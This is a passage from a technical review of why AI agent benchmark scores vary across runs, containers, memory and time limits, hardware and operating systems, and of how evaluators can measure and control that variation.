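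The same reasoning applies to an agent evaluator with ten attempts per task. If the claim is about how a model performs on ordinary machines in general, ten attempts on ten different setups are more informative than ten on one setup, and require little extra work. But this makes sense only for arbitrary choices among reasonable setups. Including a memory limit known to crash containers would just average a fault into the score.

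#### Hardware and software as sources of randomness

Two training runs can give different results even when every seed is fixed. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a calculation among thousands of parallel threads and may combine their results in a different order each time. Because computers round at each step, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) trained image classifiers repeatedly with fixed seeds and found a standard deviation in test accuracy of 0.02, compared with 0.027 when the seeds varied too. They describe this as 74% of the standard deviation. As a share of variance, the usual measure for dividing variation among sources, it is about 55%.

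Other work suggests the effect on overall scores is often small. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, ran large experiments across types of hardware and found no noticeable effect on overall accuracy. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), models trained on different types of GPU can have similar accuracy but make very different individual predictions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions* reports that the accuracy of standard image classifiers varies from run to run on a particular test set but hardly at all on the wider population of images the set came from, so much of the variation is chance in which test images a model gets right.

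Researchers can also attribute a difference to the wrong component. Pietrowski and Gajda (2021), in *Impact of GPU uncertainty on the training of predictive deep neural networks*, reported that a network learned better on a GPU than on an ordinary processor, and suggested that the GPU's randomness helped. They later retracted the paper. The difference appeared with one software library, Chainer, but not with another, PyTorch, so the probable cause was a bug in Chainer. The difference was real, but they could not tell whether it came from the hardware or a software fault until they also varied the library.

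### Reproducibility in space and in time

Randomising a setup deals with factors an evaluator is willing to vary, but often the aim is to give someone else exactly the same environment. In *Reproducibility of Build Environments through Space and Time*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2024) call an environment reproducible in space if someone can obtain exactly the same components and settings on another machine, and reproducible in time if this remains possible later. Two laboratories that set up a benchmark on the same afternoon may well get identical packages, while a third that follows the same instructions a year later does not.

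Most agent benchmarks rely on containers for both. The usual tool is Docker, which builds a container image from a Dockerfile, a list of steps such as starting from a base image, installing packages and copying in files. *Docker does not Guarantee Reproducibility*, by the same three researchers, tested whether Dockerfiles keep working over time. It repeated 5,298 builds that had succeeded on the code-hosting site GitHub between July and October 2023. Less than two years later, only 3,836 (72%) still built.

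A successful build may also produce a different environment. To check this, the researchers needed the original images, and they could retrieve 1,541. Of those, 421 no longer built, and another 127 did not yield usable package lists. That left 993 pairs of old and new images to compare. (In a version number such as 2.3.1, the 2 is the major version and the 3 the minor one.)

| Standard of comparison | Images in which every package matched | Share of 993 |
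|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same version | 57 | 6% |
| Same minor version | 254 | 26% |
| Same major version | 400 | 40% |

In half of the images, at least 21.5% of the packages had changed version or were missing from one of the two copies. Most of these changes were small. By the minor-version standard, less than 3% of packages differed in half of the images. Depending on the task, a new minor version may make no difference to an agent, or it may remove a function that the verifier calls.

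The usual advice for preventing this is to pin versions, which means naming an exact version of each package instead of accepting the newest. Malka and colleagues used regression to see which recommendations were associated with better results. Leaving packages unpinned in apt, a common Linux package installer, was associated with 2.25 times the odds of a failed build. The figure was 1.95 times for using whichever base image was currently labeled "latest" and 1.66 times for using an unofficial base image. All the recommendations together explained only about 4% of the variation in whether a build succeeded, and 13% of the variation in how many packages matched exactly. A few pinning rules were associated with slightly worse matches. Malka and colleagues warn against interpreting any of these associations as causal. Expertly written recipes did better but still sometimes failed. Of 121 recipes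 for Docker's own official images, 106 (88%) still built.

Nix, a different kind of tool, can give better results. This package manager identifies each package by a cryptographic fingerprint of its source code and everything used to build it. Malka and colleagues used Nix to rebuild 14,452 of 14,461 packages (99.94%) from a six-year-old collection. They used Nix's archive of source code and prebuilt dependencies, so the test doesn't show that one could rebuild the entire collection from scratch.

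#### Stored images and recipes

Sharing a Dockerfile does not preserve a software environment as reliably as sharing the finished image, though some scientific papers treat the two as equivalent. If a Dockerfile installs a package without specifying a version, building from it in 2023 and again in 2025 can install different releases of that package and its dependencies. An image stored in 2023 already contains the installed files, so a later user gets those same files even if the package server is offline or no longer has the old release.

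An image can be reused only while somebody keeps it available. Malka and colleagues found the original storage location of 3,620 images, and 2,079 of them were no longer accessible. An image is also harder to inspect or modify than a recipe, which is short and readable. Benchmark authors who want the advantages of both can publish the recipe with the image and its digest, a fingerprint that lets others confirm they have the same files.

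An image also doesn't contain the whole environment. Containers share the core of the operating system with the machine they run on, and the image doesn't specify that machine's speed or how much memory the container may use. The image can't control what an agent downloads during an attempt. Even with a perfectly preserved image, dependencies can drift if the agent or the test script installs the newest version of a package.

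### What is different about agents

The older findings apply directly to the fixed parts of an agent evaluation, such as verifiers, which can be flaky, and images, which can change when rebuilt. The new factor is that the agent reacts to its environment. The programs in the compiler experiments performed the same calculation wherever their stack was in memory, but an agent that sees an error message may install another package, rewrite its solution to avoid the error, or give up.

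Small differences therefore have many chances to change what an agent does. If differences between two machines have a 1% chance of changing the agent's action at each step, its path has a 39% chance of diverging within 50 steps and an 87% chance within 200. Training a neural network is also a long chain of dependent steps. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* found that very different sources of randomness all had similar effects on the resulting models, and it attributes this similarity to the instability of training.

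An agent that takes a different path in a different environment does not necessarily do worse. It can notice a missing package and install it, whereas an ordinary script would stop, so adaptability may cancel some environmental differences and amplify others. The neural-network studies also show that individual results can change a lot while the average barely changes, so an agent might solve a different set of tasks on another machine and get nearly the same score.

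Agents also make causal analysis harder. Mytkowicz and colleagues could hold the stack's address constant, rerun the program and expect nearly the same timing unless the address mattered. An agent's path varies between attempts even when the environment doesn't change, so an evaluator needs many attempts before and after fixing a suspected fault to tell whether the fix made a difference.

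## Experiments on repeated runs, memory, hardware and time limits

The number of attempts an evaluator needs before and after a fix depends on how much scores vary between identical runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified with three open models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training on coding; and the larger Devstral-2. Each model ran with two scaffolds and at two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, a word or piece of a word. Each of the 12 resulting configurations attempted all 500 problems ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

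The best and worst of each configuration's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, DeepSWE-preview with the simpler scaffold solved 28.8% of the problems in its worst run and 32.4% in its best. These ranges overstate how far apart two runs usually are, because they compare the extremes of ten. The standard deviation between runs of the same configuration was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs of the same agent will differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time and by at least 3 points about one time in six.

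Bjarnason and colleagues also give a formula for the number of runs each agent needs:

n = 2 · ((1.96 + 0.84) · σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference between the two agents. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Smaller benchmarks need more runs because averaging over fewer tasks leaves more random variation in the score. If Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks are about as unpredictable as SWE-bench's, σ is about 3.6 points, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 50 runs of each agent.

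### How one word changes the outcome

Bjarnason and colleagues found that setting the temperature to zero never lowered the standard deviation across repeated runs, even though a model at that temperature always picks its most likely next token and should in theory produce identical runs. For Qwen3-32B with the simpler scaffold, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Runs can still differ because servers handle many requests at once, and the rounding differences described earlier can change which of two nearly equal tokens the model picks. Zero temperature also cut DeepSWE-preview's average with the simpler scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%.

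A model bases each token on all the text before it, so once two runs differ by one token, the probabilities of all later tokens differ too, and eventually so do the commands. In one pair of runs at zero temperature, Qwen3-32B had to make Django's Paginator class work with Python's standard loops. The first 93 tokens of its reasoning were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and inserted the new code where it caused a syntax error. The second searched a whole directory, studied the code more carefully and solved the task.

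These two runs diverged before either had run a command, so the container did not cause the difference. Early divergence is typical. For DeepSWE-preview with the simpler scaffold, the median first difference came at the fifth token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th token at temperature zero. Transcripts from two machines will therefore differ whether or not the machines affect the results, so evaluators have to compare success rates instead.

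An agent's total score varies much less between runs than its results on individual problems. With the more elaborate scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems in an average run. Given five attempts at each problem, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. More than a third of the problems would therefore be solved in some attempts but not others, yet the standard deviation of the total score was only 1.5 points. The stronger Devstral-2 was more consistent. With the simpler scaffold, it would solve 76.2% at least once and 49.1% every time. Neither scaffold ever shortened the conversation. Many current products do, which could add more variation.

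### Why a memory limit can kill a healthy container

Besides this random variation, a memory limit can affect scores systematically. The two memory settings described earlier are the guaranteed allocation, which the host machine reserves for a container, and the kill threshold. A container may borrow memory between these two levels if the host has some to spare.

Coding agents need that margin because they use memory in short bursts. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the memory usage of the scaffold Claude Code every second across 144 runs of coding tasks, with no memory limit. The scaffold itself needed a steady 185 megabytes or so. When the agent ran tests or installed packages, usage typically jumped to between 500 megabytes and 2 gigabytes for a second or two. In the most extreme case, a task on a medical-imaging library, usage averaged 264 megabytes and peaked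 at 4,060.

Suppose an evaluator gives that container 2,048 megabytes, the amount in Harbor's sample configuration, as both guarantee and threshold. The burst kills the container, although it uses only 13% of that memory on average. If the evaluator raises the threshold to 6,144 megabytes, three times the guarantee, the container survives and the host still reserves only 2,048. Reserving enough for the peak would also work, but Zheng and colleagues calculate that more than 90% of the memory would then be wasted. Most tasks are less demanding than this one. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports peaks of only two to four times the average in coding tasks, and none above 156 megabytes.

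Extra processors can cause a memory failure. In a Terminal-Bench task that involves building the machine-learning library Caffe, the build starts more parallel jobs when it detects more processors, and together they can exhaust the container's memory. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company Z.ai fixed this by limiting the number of processors visible to the task.

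A testing system may not enforce its published limits. *AOS-Bench* (2026) reports a limit of 8 gigabytes per container but adds that nothing enforced it and that usage sometimes exceeded it.

### Anthropic's six configurations

Anthropic found that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the public leaderboard and that container errors were causing as many as 6% of tasks to fail. Its system guaranteed each task the recommended resources but also treated that amount as the limit. The company hosting the leaderboard's containers let them temporarily exceed the recommendation.

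Anthropic then ran the benchmark in six configurations, from this strict setting (1x) through increasing amounts of headroom to no limit at all. The Claude model, the scaffold and the tasks stayed the same. It reports figures for three of the six:

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | Less than 2 points higher (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

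Between 1x and 3x, errors fell by 3.7 points, but the score showed no clear change. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 40% of the time (p = 0.40). Anthropic found that most attempts that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway. Beyond 3x, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4 points, so more than 2 points of the rise must have come from attempts that would not have crashed at 3x. Anthropic attributes this to agents now being able to use approaches that need a lot of memory or processing power, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

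This supports Anthropic's view that extra resources make the test more reliable up to about 3x the recommended amount and make it easier beyond that. The 3x boundary is uncertain, though, because a nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a real gain of 2 points. Detecting a gain that small on 89 tasks takes a great many runs, and Anthropic doesn't say how many it made. The recommended resources also include processors, so memory may not account for all 6 points.

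Anthropic advises benchmark designers to specify the guarantee and the threshold separately, and to set the threshold so that scores at the two levels "fall within noise of each other". Terminal-Bench followed this method for version 4.0. However, small calibration experiments are so noisy that almost any threshold will meet this criterion. It would be safer to decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable and do enough runs to detect a difference of that size.

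SWE-bench showed a weaker version of the same trend. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each at several memory levels. The score rose with each increase in memory and was 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline. Anthropic reports no p-value. If the model was as variable as the median configuration in Bjarnason and colleagues' study, two identical setups would differ by that much about one time in eight. The steady rise makes a real effect more likely, but any effect is small, and SWE-bench tasks need less memory.

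#### Counting the crashes

Evaluators handle crashed attempts differently. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) counts failures against the model whatever the cause. Buchanan and colleagues exclude infrastructure errors, about 27% of the attempts in their data, when they analyse why agents fail. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) excludes cancellations caused by the testing system but grades an attempt as usual if the agent itself ran out of memory.

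Whether crashed attempts are excluded or counted as failures can matter as much as the memory limit. If a model solves 60% of all attempts and 5.8% of attempts crash, excluding the crashes raises its score to 63.7%. The higher figure is accurate only if the crashed attempts would have succeeded as often as the others. Anthropic's data suggest they would have done worse, so the true score would be between the two figures.

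### Which models a limit favours

The Bayesian-network task described earlier, bn-fit-modify, shows why a resource limit might not lower every model's score by the same amount. Installing large packages works only with generous memory, while writing the mathematics from scratch works either way. The limit therefore affects whether the task favors agents that use resources economically or agents that make good use of large tools. Both are reasonable to test, but the scores mean different things. Since bn-fit-modify is one of 89 tasks, it can change the gap between two models by at most 1.1 points, so a large difference in how the limit affects models would require many tasks like it.

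Anthropic repeated its main experiment on other Claude models and found an effect in the same direction, though its size varied. It published no figures for these models and did not rigorously test other companies' models.

Gupta and colleagues at Amazon ran 13 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with one scaffold, five times under the benchmark's limits and five times with the memory and time limits removed. Gains in the table are calculated from unrounded scores.

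| Model | With limits (%) | Without limits (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7 | 74.6 | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.7 | 74.2 | 9.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9 | 83.1 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4 | 72.4 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.6 | 79.1 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1 | 80.7 | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.2 | 54.8 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | 68.8 | 73.7 | 4.9 |
| Grok 4.2 | 52.4 | 56.4 | 4.1 |
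| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1 | 76.0 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.6 | 66.3 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.6 | 43.4 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8 | 42.5 | 0.7 |

All 13 models improved without the limits, by 5.6 points on average. Gupta and colleagues summarise the gain as roughly 5 to 10 points, which overstates it, since six of the models gained less than 5. Some rankings changed. GPT-5.3 led Claude Opus 4.6 by about 1 point with the limits and trailed it by about 2.5 without them. GPT-5.2 went from 1 point behind Gemini 3 Flash to 8 points ahead, a relative gain of 9 points.

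There is strong evidence that removing the limits raises scores, but only suggestive evidence that it changes which model is better. Each score has a 95% interval of about 4 points either way. With intervals that wide, the measured gains would differ between models about as much as they did even if every model had truly gained 5.6 points. The intervals are probably too wide for comparing gains, though, because they allow for luck in the choice of tasks, and every model attempted the same tasks both times.

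### Time limits

Gupta and colleagues removed two limits at once, and the time limit may have mattered more. Most of their gains came from a handful of tasks that repeatedly ran out of time, including gpt2-codegolf and torch-pipeline-parallelism. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired Terminal-Bench 2.0 to make version 2.1, the only change they made to those two tasks was to increase the memory allowance. Average pass rates rose from 15.0% to 18.3% and from 8.3% to 10.0%, which could easily be chance. Because they raised the memory limit by a limited amount rather than removing it, this is only weak evidence that the time limit mattered more.

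An agent's time limit normally covers the time the model takes to reply as well as the time its commands take to run. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) lists limits of 900 to 7,200 seconds for Terminal-Bench 2.0's hard tasks. If a model takes 15 seconds to reply and each command takes 5 seconds, the agent gets 45 turns in 900 seconds. If the model's servers are busy and replies take 30 seconds, the agent loses almost half of those turns and gets 25, even though the model and container are unchanged.

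Buchanan and colleagues extended the time limits on Terminal-Bench 2.1 to as much as 32 times the standard, so a task with a 15-minute limit could run for eight hours. At the standard limits, more than half of all failed attempts had run out of time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex, the company's own scaffold, than with Terminal-Bench's standard scaffold, Terminus-2. With the longer limits, most of that gap disappeared, and for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex had mostly helped the models finish sooner rather than solve harder problems, which an evaluator who saw only the standard results could have missed. That speed is still valuable to customers. Even with more time, the small open models in the study levelled off with many tasks unsolved.

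Time limits can also affect models unequally. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), the time limit stopped 8.7% to 12.6% of a larger model's runs, depending on the tasks and hardware, but only 0.3% of a smaller model's. The two models ran on different machines, so their size may not explain the whole difference.

A deadline can reverse a conclusion about how to design an agent. *JevSpawn* (2026) tested whether agents play the number puzzle 2048 better when allowed more turns. Without a deadline, raising the maximum from 36 turns to 108 increased the average score from 315 to 1,102. With a 300-second deadline, 85% of the 108-turn games ran out of time and the average fell to 125. This reversal depends on a harsh rule that gave zero to any game that ran out of time. Terminal-Bench instead grades whatever the agent has left behind, and Buchanan and colleagues found that 11.8%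 of the timed-out attempts they analysed passed.

Extra time does not help an agent that has already stopped. *AlphaDiana* (2026) compared several scaffolds on reasoning problems with checkable answers and found no consistent relation between how long a system ran and how accurate it was.

### Testing the 3-point rule

Anthropic concludes from its experiments that readers should be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the setups are documented and matched. It gets 3 points by adding the spread of just under 2 points between 1x and 3x to a sampling error of 1 to 2 points.

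The rule is too lenient for leaderboards that report one run per model. Two runs of the same agent on SWE-bench Verified can easily differ by 3 points on the same machine, so a gap of that size could be noise even when the setups are documented and matched. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, each score has a 95% interval of about ±4 points even with five runs per model. Anthropic's "1 to 2 points" is closer to one standard error, about half that width.

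It is also too lenient when the setups differ greatly. When Gupta and colleagues removed the limits, ten of the 13 models they tested gained more than 3 points, and published evaluations vary widely in the computing resources they provide. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes giving every Terminal-Bench 2.0 container 32 processors and 48 gigabytes of memory. According to Buchanan and colleagues, Anthropic's published score for Claude Opus 4.6 came from containers capped at three times each task's recommended resources. A 5-point gap between two such scores could be due entirely to the difference in hardware.

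A gap of less than 3 points can be real if both models ran many times on matched machines. On SWE-bench Verified, nine runs of each model are enough to detect a 2-point difference. The 3-point rule therefore works best for averaged scores from setups that differ moderately in memory and processors but share a time limit. The 3-point figure comes from one company's experiments with mainly one model on one benchmark. The SWE-bench result suggests that the allowance for resources could be smaller where tasks need little memory.

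### Replaying speed benchmarks on different machines

Hardware has a more direct effect when the task is to make a program faster, because the verifier measures running time. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined three such benchmarks: GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency. Each task has a reference solution, a human-written change that made the program faster when the designers built the benchmark. Chen and colleagues ran all 740 reference solutions three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, for a total of 12 runs per solution. Two of the types had Intel processors and two had AMD, released between 2019 and 2025, and all had 64 virtual processors and 256 gigabytes of memory.

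A reference solution passed the weaker of two checks if it beat the original program in all 12 replays. To pass the stricter check, it also had to meet the benchmark's own rule for admitting a task. GSO, for example, normally requires a speedup of at least 1.2 times on each selected test, and SWE-Perf requires a statistically supported gain of more than 5%.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster in all 12 replays | Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 |
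|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 (38%) |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 (8%) |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 (83%) |

SWE-Perf did worst because its reference solutions produced much smaller speedups. The median reference solution cut running time by only 0.03% on SWE-Perf, compared with 54% on GSO and 56% on SWE-fficiency, so a tiny shift in timing on SWE-Perf can turn a gain into a loss. The SWE-Perf figure is a cautious estimate that counts only the gain the timings statistically support, so the raw speedups are probably somewhat larger. SWE-Perf's timings were the least noisy of the three, with a typical standard deviation across a task's 12 replays of 1.4 percentage points of running time, compared with 2.4 for SWE-fficiency and 3.8 for GSO. Chen and colleagues suggest that the workloads also contribute to SWE-Perf's poor result. SWE-Perf times a project's ordinary unit tests,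 which may barely use the code that the solution improved, while the other two benchmarks use workloads chosen or written to test speed.

Even a task with a 95% chance of passing each replay, independently of the others, would pass all 12 only 54% of the time. The low counts therefore reflect both differences between machines and ordinary variation on the same machine, so they don't show how much the type of processor contributed.

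The replays involved no agents, so the results concern only grading. They matter to agents' scores because GSO counts a patch as a success only if it is correct and at least as fast as the reference solution. A patch about as fast as the reference could pass on one machine and fail on another. A few reference solutions could not be graded. One GSO task failed because it depended on a processor instruction that did not work on every machine.

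## Tests across operating systems and processor types

Memory and time limits determine how much an agent can do. The operating system affects how the agent has to do it, because a command that works on Linux may fail or not exist on Windows. Most coding benchmarks run only on Linux, although many people use coding agents on Windows or macOS.

### What changes for the agent

An agent types commands into a shell, the program that interprets them. Linux and macOS normally provide Bash or the similar Zsh, while Windows provides PowerShell and the older cmd.exe. Models often write Bash regardless of the shell. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a session in which an agent deploying a website joined two commands with `&&`, which that version of PowerShell rejected. The agent then ran the commands separately.

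Mistakes like this may lower scores only slightly, because the agent can see from the error message what went wrong. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested a small model on Windows with and without a note naming the platform and its commands. The note cut invalid commands from 1.00 to 0.33 per run but did not detectably change the score. They ran each version only six times, so they could have missed even a large effect.

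Other differences are harder to notice:

- **Paths.** Windows separates folders with a backslash, which Bash and many programming languages treat as a special character, so an agent may have to double it or put the path in quotation marks.
- **File locking.** Windows normally refuses to delete a file that another program has open, while Linux allows it. A test that deletes its temporary files too early can pass on Linux and fail on Windows.
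- **Line endings.** Windows traditionally ends each line of text with two characters and Linux with one, so a test that compares files exactly can reject correct text.
- **Build tools.** A C++ project that builds with the GCC compiler on Linux may need Microsoft's compiler and different libraries on Windows.

Containers also make it harder to test agents on Windows and macOS. A Linux container needs a Linux kernel, so the Windows instructions in SWE-bench's *Docker Setup Guide* include installing WSL 2, which runs Linux inside Windows. Someone who runs SWE-bench on a Windows laptop is therefore still testing the agent on Linux. Windows has its own containers, but many scaffolds don't support them. In *RepoLaunch*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found no public macOS container image with a command line and left macOS out of their tests. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes using 30 physical Mac minis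 instead of containers.

### x86 and ARM processors

Intel and AMD make x86 processors, while recent Macs and some cloud servers use ARM. A program compiled for one family cannot run directly on the other. When a reviewer for *AutoAppendix* (2025) started an ARM container image on an x86 machine, the container stopped immediately with an "exec format error". An emulator can translate the instructions, but emulation is slow.

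SWE-bench recommends x86 and calls its ARM support experimental. According to *How do I run SWE-bench on Apple Silicon or AWS Graviton*, 1,798 of the 2,294 original problems can run directly on ARM. The other 496 need packages that have no published ARM binaries. Tests ran 6.3 times faster directly on ARM than under emulation. At that rate, a 10-minute test suite would take over an hour under emulation and could exceed its time limit.

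This comparison is between two ways of using an ARM machine, so it doesn't show whether agents score differently on ARM and x86. Different package versions can also confound a comparison of ARM with x86. Some of the new ARM images contained a later release of the Pygments package. That release, rather than the processor, made tests fail until the developer restored the older one.

### OS-Bench's 6-point gap

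In *OS-BENCH*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can make software for one operating system work on another. They ran each project's tests on Linux and Windows, found code that ran on only one of them, and removed it. The agent has to restore the missing support with a patch that passes the tests on the target system without breaking the tests on the other.

The benchmark has 140 tasks from 111 projects, 91 for Linux and 49 for Windows. Of the six models, Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the Linux tasks, solving 24 (26.4%) with the OpenHands scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on the Windows tasks, solving 10 (20.4%) with Win-agent.

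The 6-point gap between the best Linux and Windows scores can't be attributed to the operating system alone, because the scaffolds also differed. The Linux tasks ran with Claude Code, OpenHands and SWE-agent, none of which supports Windows containers, while the Windows tasks ran only with Win-agent. On Linux, changing the scaffold moved Claude Sonnet 5's score from 11.0% to 23.1%, a difference twice as large as the gap between the operating systems. The best Linux score was also the highest of 18 combinations of model and scaffold, compared with only six for Windows, so chance would tend to raise the best Linux score more.

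The tasks differed too. Go projects account for 37% of the Windows tasks and 22% of the Linux ones. Reweighting the best Linux result to match the Windows mix of languages lowers it only from 26.4% to 25.5%, but the tasks may differ in other ways. The 29 projects with a task in each direction don't provide matched pairs, because one task removes Linux code and the other removes Windows code. With so few tasks, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −8 to +20 points.

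Win-agent's tools closely match SWE-agent's, except that it uses PowerShell instead of Bash. Comparing these two scaffolds removes part of the confounding:

| Model | Linux tasks, SWE-agent (%) | Windows tasks, Win-agent (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.7 | 20.4 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20.9 | 10.2 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11.0 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25.3 | 16.3 | 8.9 |
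| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.9 | 4.1 | 16.8 |

Five of the six models did worse on the Windows tasks, and the average gap was about 9 points. The gap remains when the scaffolds are better matched, but differences between the tasks could still explain it.

The grading rule affects scores even more. If a patch had to pass only on its target system, the best scores would be 54.9% on the Linux tasks and 26.5% on the Windows tasks, a gap of 28 points. The stricter rule lowers scores more on the Linux tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol with Claude Code produced 50 patches that passed on Linux, but 28 of them had no confirmed pass on Windows, where the agent could not run the tests.

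Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison mixes differences in tasks, models and scaffolds. They say Win-agent also supports Linux containers, but they report no Linux run with it.

### SWE-bench-Live on Linux and Windows

Li and colleagues built Win-agent for an earlier comparison on SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark made from recent bug reports. RepoLaunch, their agent for installing and building software projects, prepared the environments. All figures are percentages of tasks solved:

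| Model | Linux, SWE-agent | Linux, OpenHands | Linux, Claude Code | Windows, Win-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0 | 37.2 | 39.3 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34.8 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.4 | 27.8 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.0 | 23.6 | 28.4 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.9 | 25.4 | – | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus | 22.7 | 21.2 | 18.3 | 20.0 |

Li and colleagues write that success rates drop on Windows for all models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly higher on Windows than with any Linux scaffold. That gain and its lead over GPT-5.5 on Windows are both too small to be strong evidence of a real difference. Li and colleagues give the number of Windows tasks as 65, but their percentages fit 60, which would put the two models only two tasks apart.

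Scaffolds and tasks differ here as well. A language model sorted the bug reports and sent only Windows-specific ones to the Windows set. These bugs often needed only simple code changes, such as converting a file path, but agents had more trouble running the projects and reproducing the bugs. Easier coding may therefore have hidden some of the difficulty of working on Windows. The hardware also differed greatly, with 96 processor cores and 1 terabyte of memory on Linux, compared with 16 cores and 16 gigabytes on Windows.

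Even the Linux scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may not be comparable, because the two models apparently attempted different sets of C and C++ tasks. GPT-5.5's scores are consistent with a set of 66 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's with a set of 48. The sizes of their drops on Windows are therefore not directly comparable.

RepoLaunch's own results come closer to holding the agent constant. With GPT-5, RepoLaunch built 78.9% of 152 project versions on Linux, in an average of 25 steps, and 60.5% of 200 on Windows, in an average of 41. But the projects differed, and the agent had a higher step limit on Windows. Without images containing the usual tools for each programming language, the success rate fell by 12 percentage points on Linux and 14.5 on Windows.

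### Computer-use benchmarks

Computer-use agents look at screenshots and operate the mouse and keyboard, so the same scaffold can work on several operating systems with few changes. *OSWorld* (2024) comes closest to a matched experiment. It adapted 43 Linux tasks to Windows and gave both versions to GPT-4V, which solved 4.88% on Linux and 2.55% on Windows, a difference of about one task. The design is good, but GPT-4V failed almost every task on both systems, so its scores are weak evidence about the effect of the operating system.

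Later studies tested more capable agents but matched tasks less closely across operating systems. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) took about two thirds of its 154 tasks from OSWorld and modified them for Windows. *Agent S* (2024) reports results for one agent on both benchmarks. The agent scored lower on Windows in all five applications that the benchmarks share, for example 29% compared with 52% in the code editor VS Code, but the tasks were not identical. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) tested the same model and interface on Linux, Windows and macOS, but used a different benchmark on each.

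Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Omni*, provide the best recent evidence. They wrote 48 tasks for each system, gave every model the same kind of screenshots, and also tested people who had not seen the tasks. These are the desktop results, leaving out two small models that solved almost nothing:

| | Linux (%) | Windows (%) | macOS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.6 | 78.4 | 79.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
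| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.4 | 62.5 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.8 | 58.3 | 39.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.8 | 6.3 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.0 | 20.8 | 4.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 6.3 | 6.3 | 4.2 |

The three leading models scored 23 to 38 points lower on Windows than on Linux, a gap too large to be due to chance. People did slightly better on Windows, so the Windows tasks were not harder for everyone.

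The Windows and macOS tasks may still have been harder for agents. Shen and colleagues matched tasks across systems by the number of steps they expected a person to need, which is only a rough guide to difficulty for a model. The software also differed. Nine of the applications they wrote, including a spreadsheet and an email program, run only in a browser on the Linux machine. The results are strong evidence that these agents were worse at the Windows and macOS tasks, but the operating system is only one possible reason. They also provide little evidence about coding agents, which mostly use a shell.

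Grading faults can also look like operating-system effects. *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduced 676 tasks for macOS. When *Qwen-CUA*'s developers ran them, the agent received zero on all 12 clock tasks, although recordings suggest that it had done them correctly. Crediting all 12 would raise the agent's overall score from 69.2% to 71.0%.

### A crossed design

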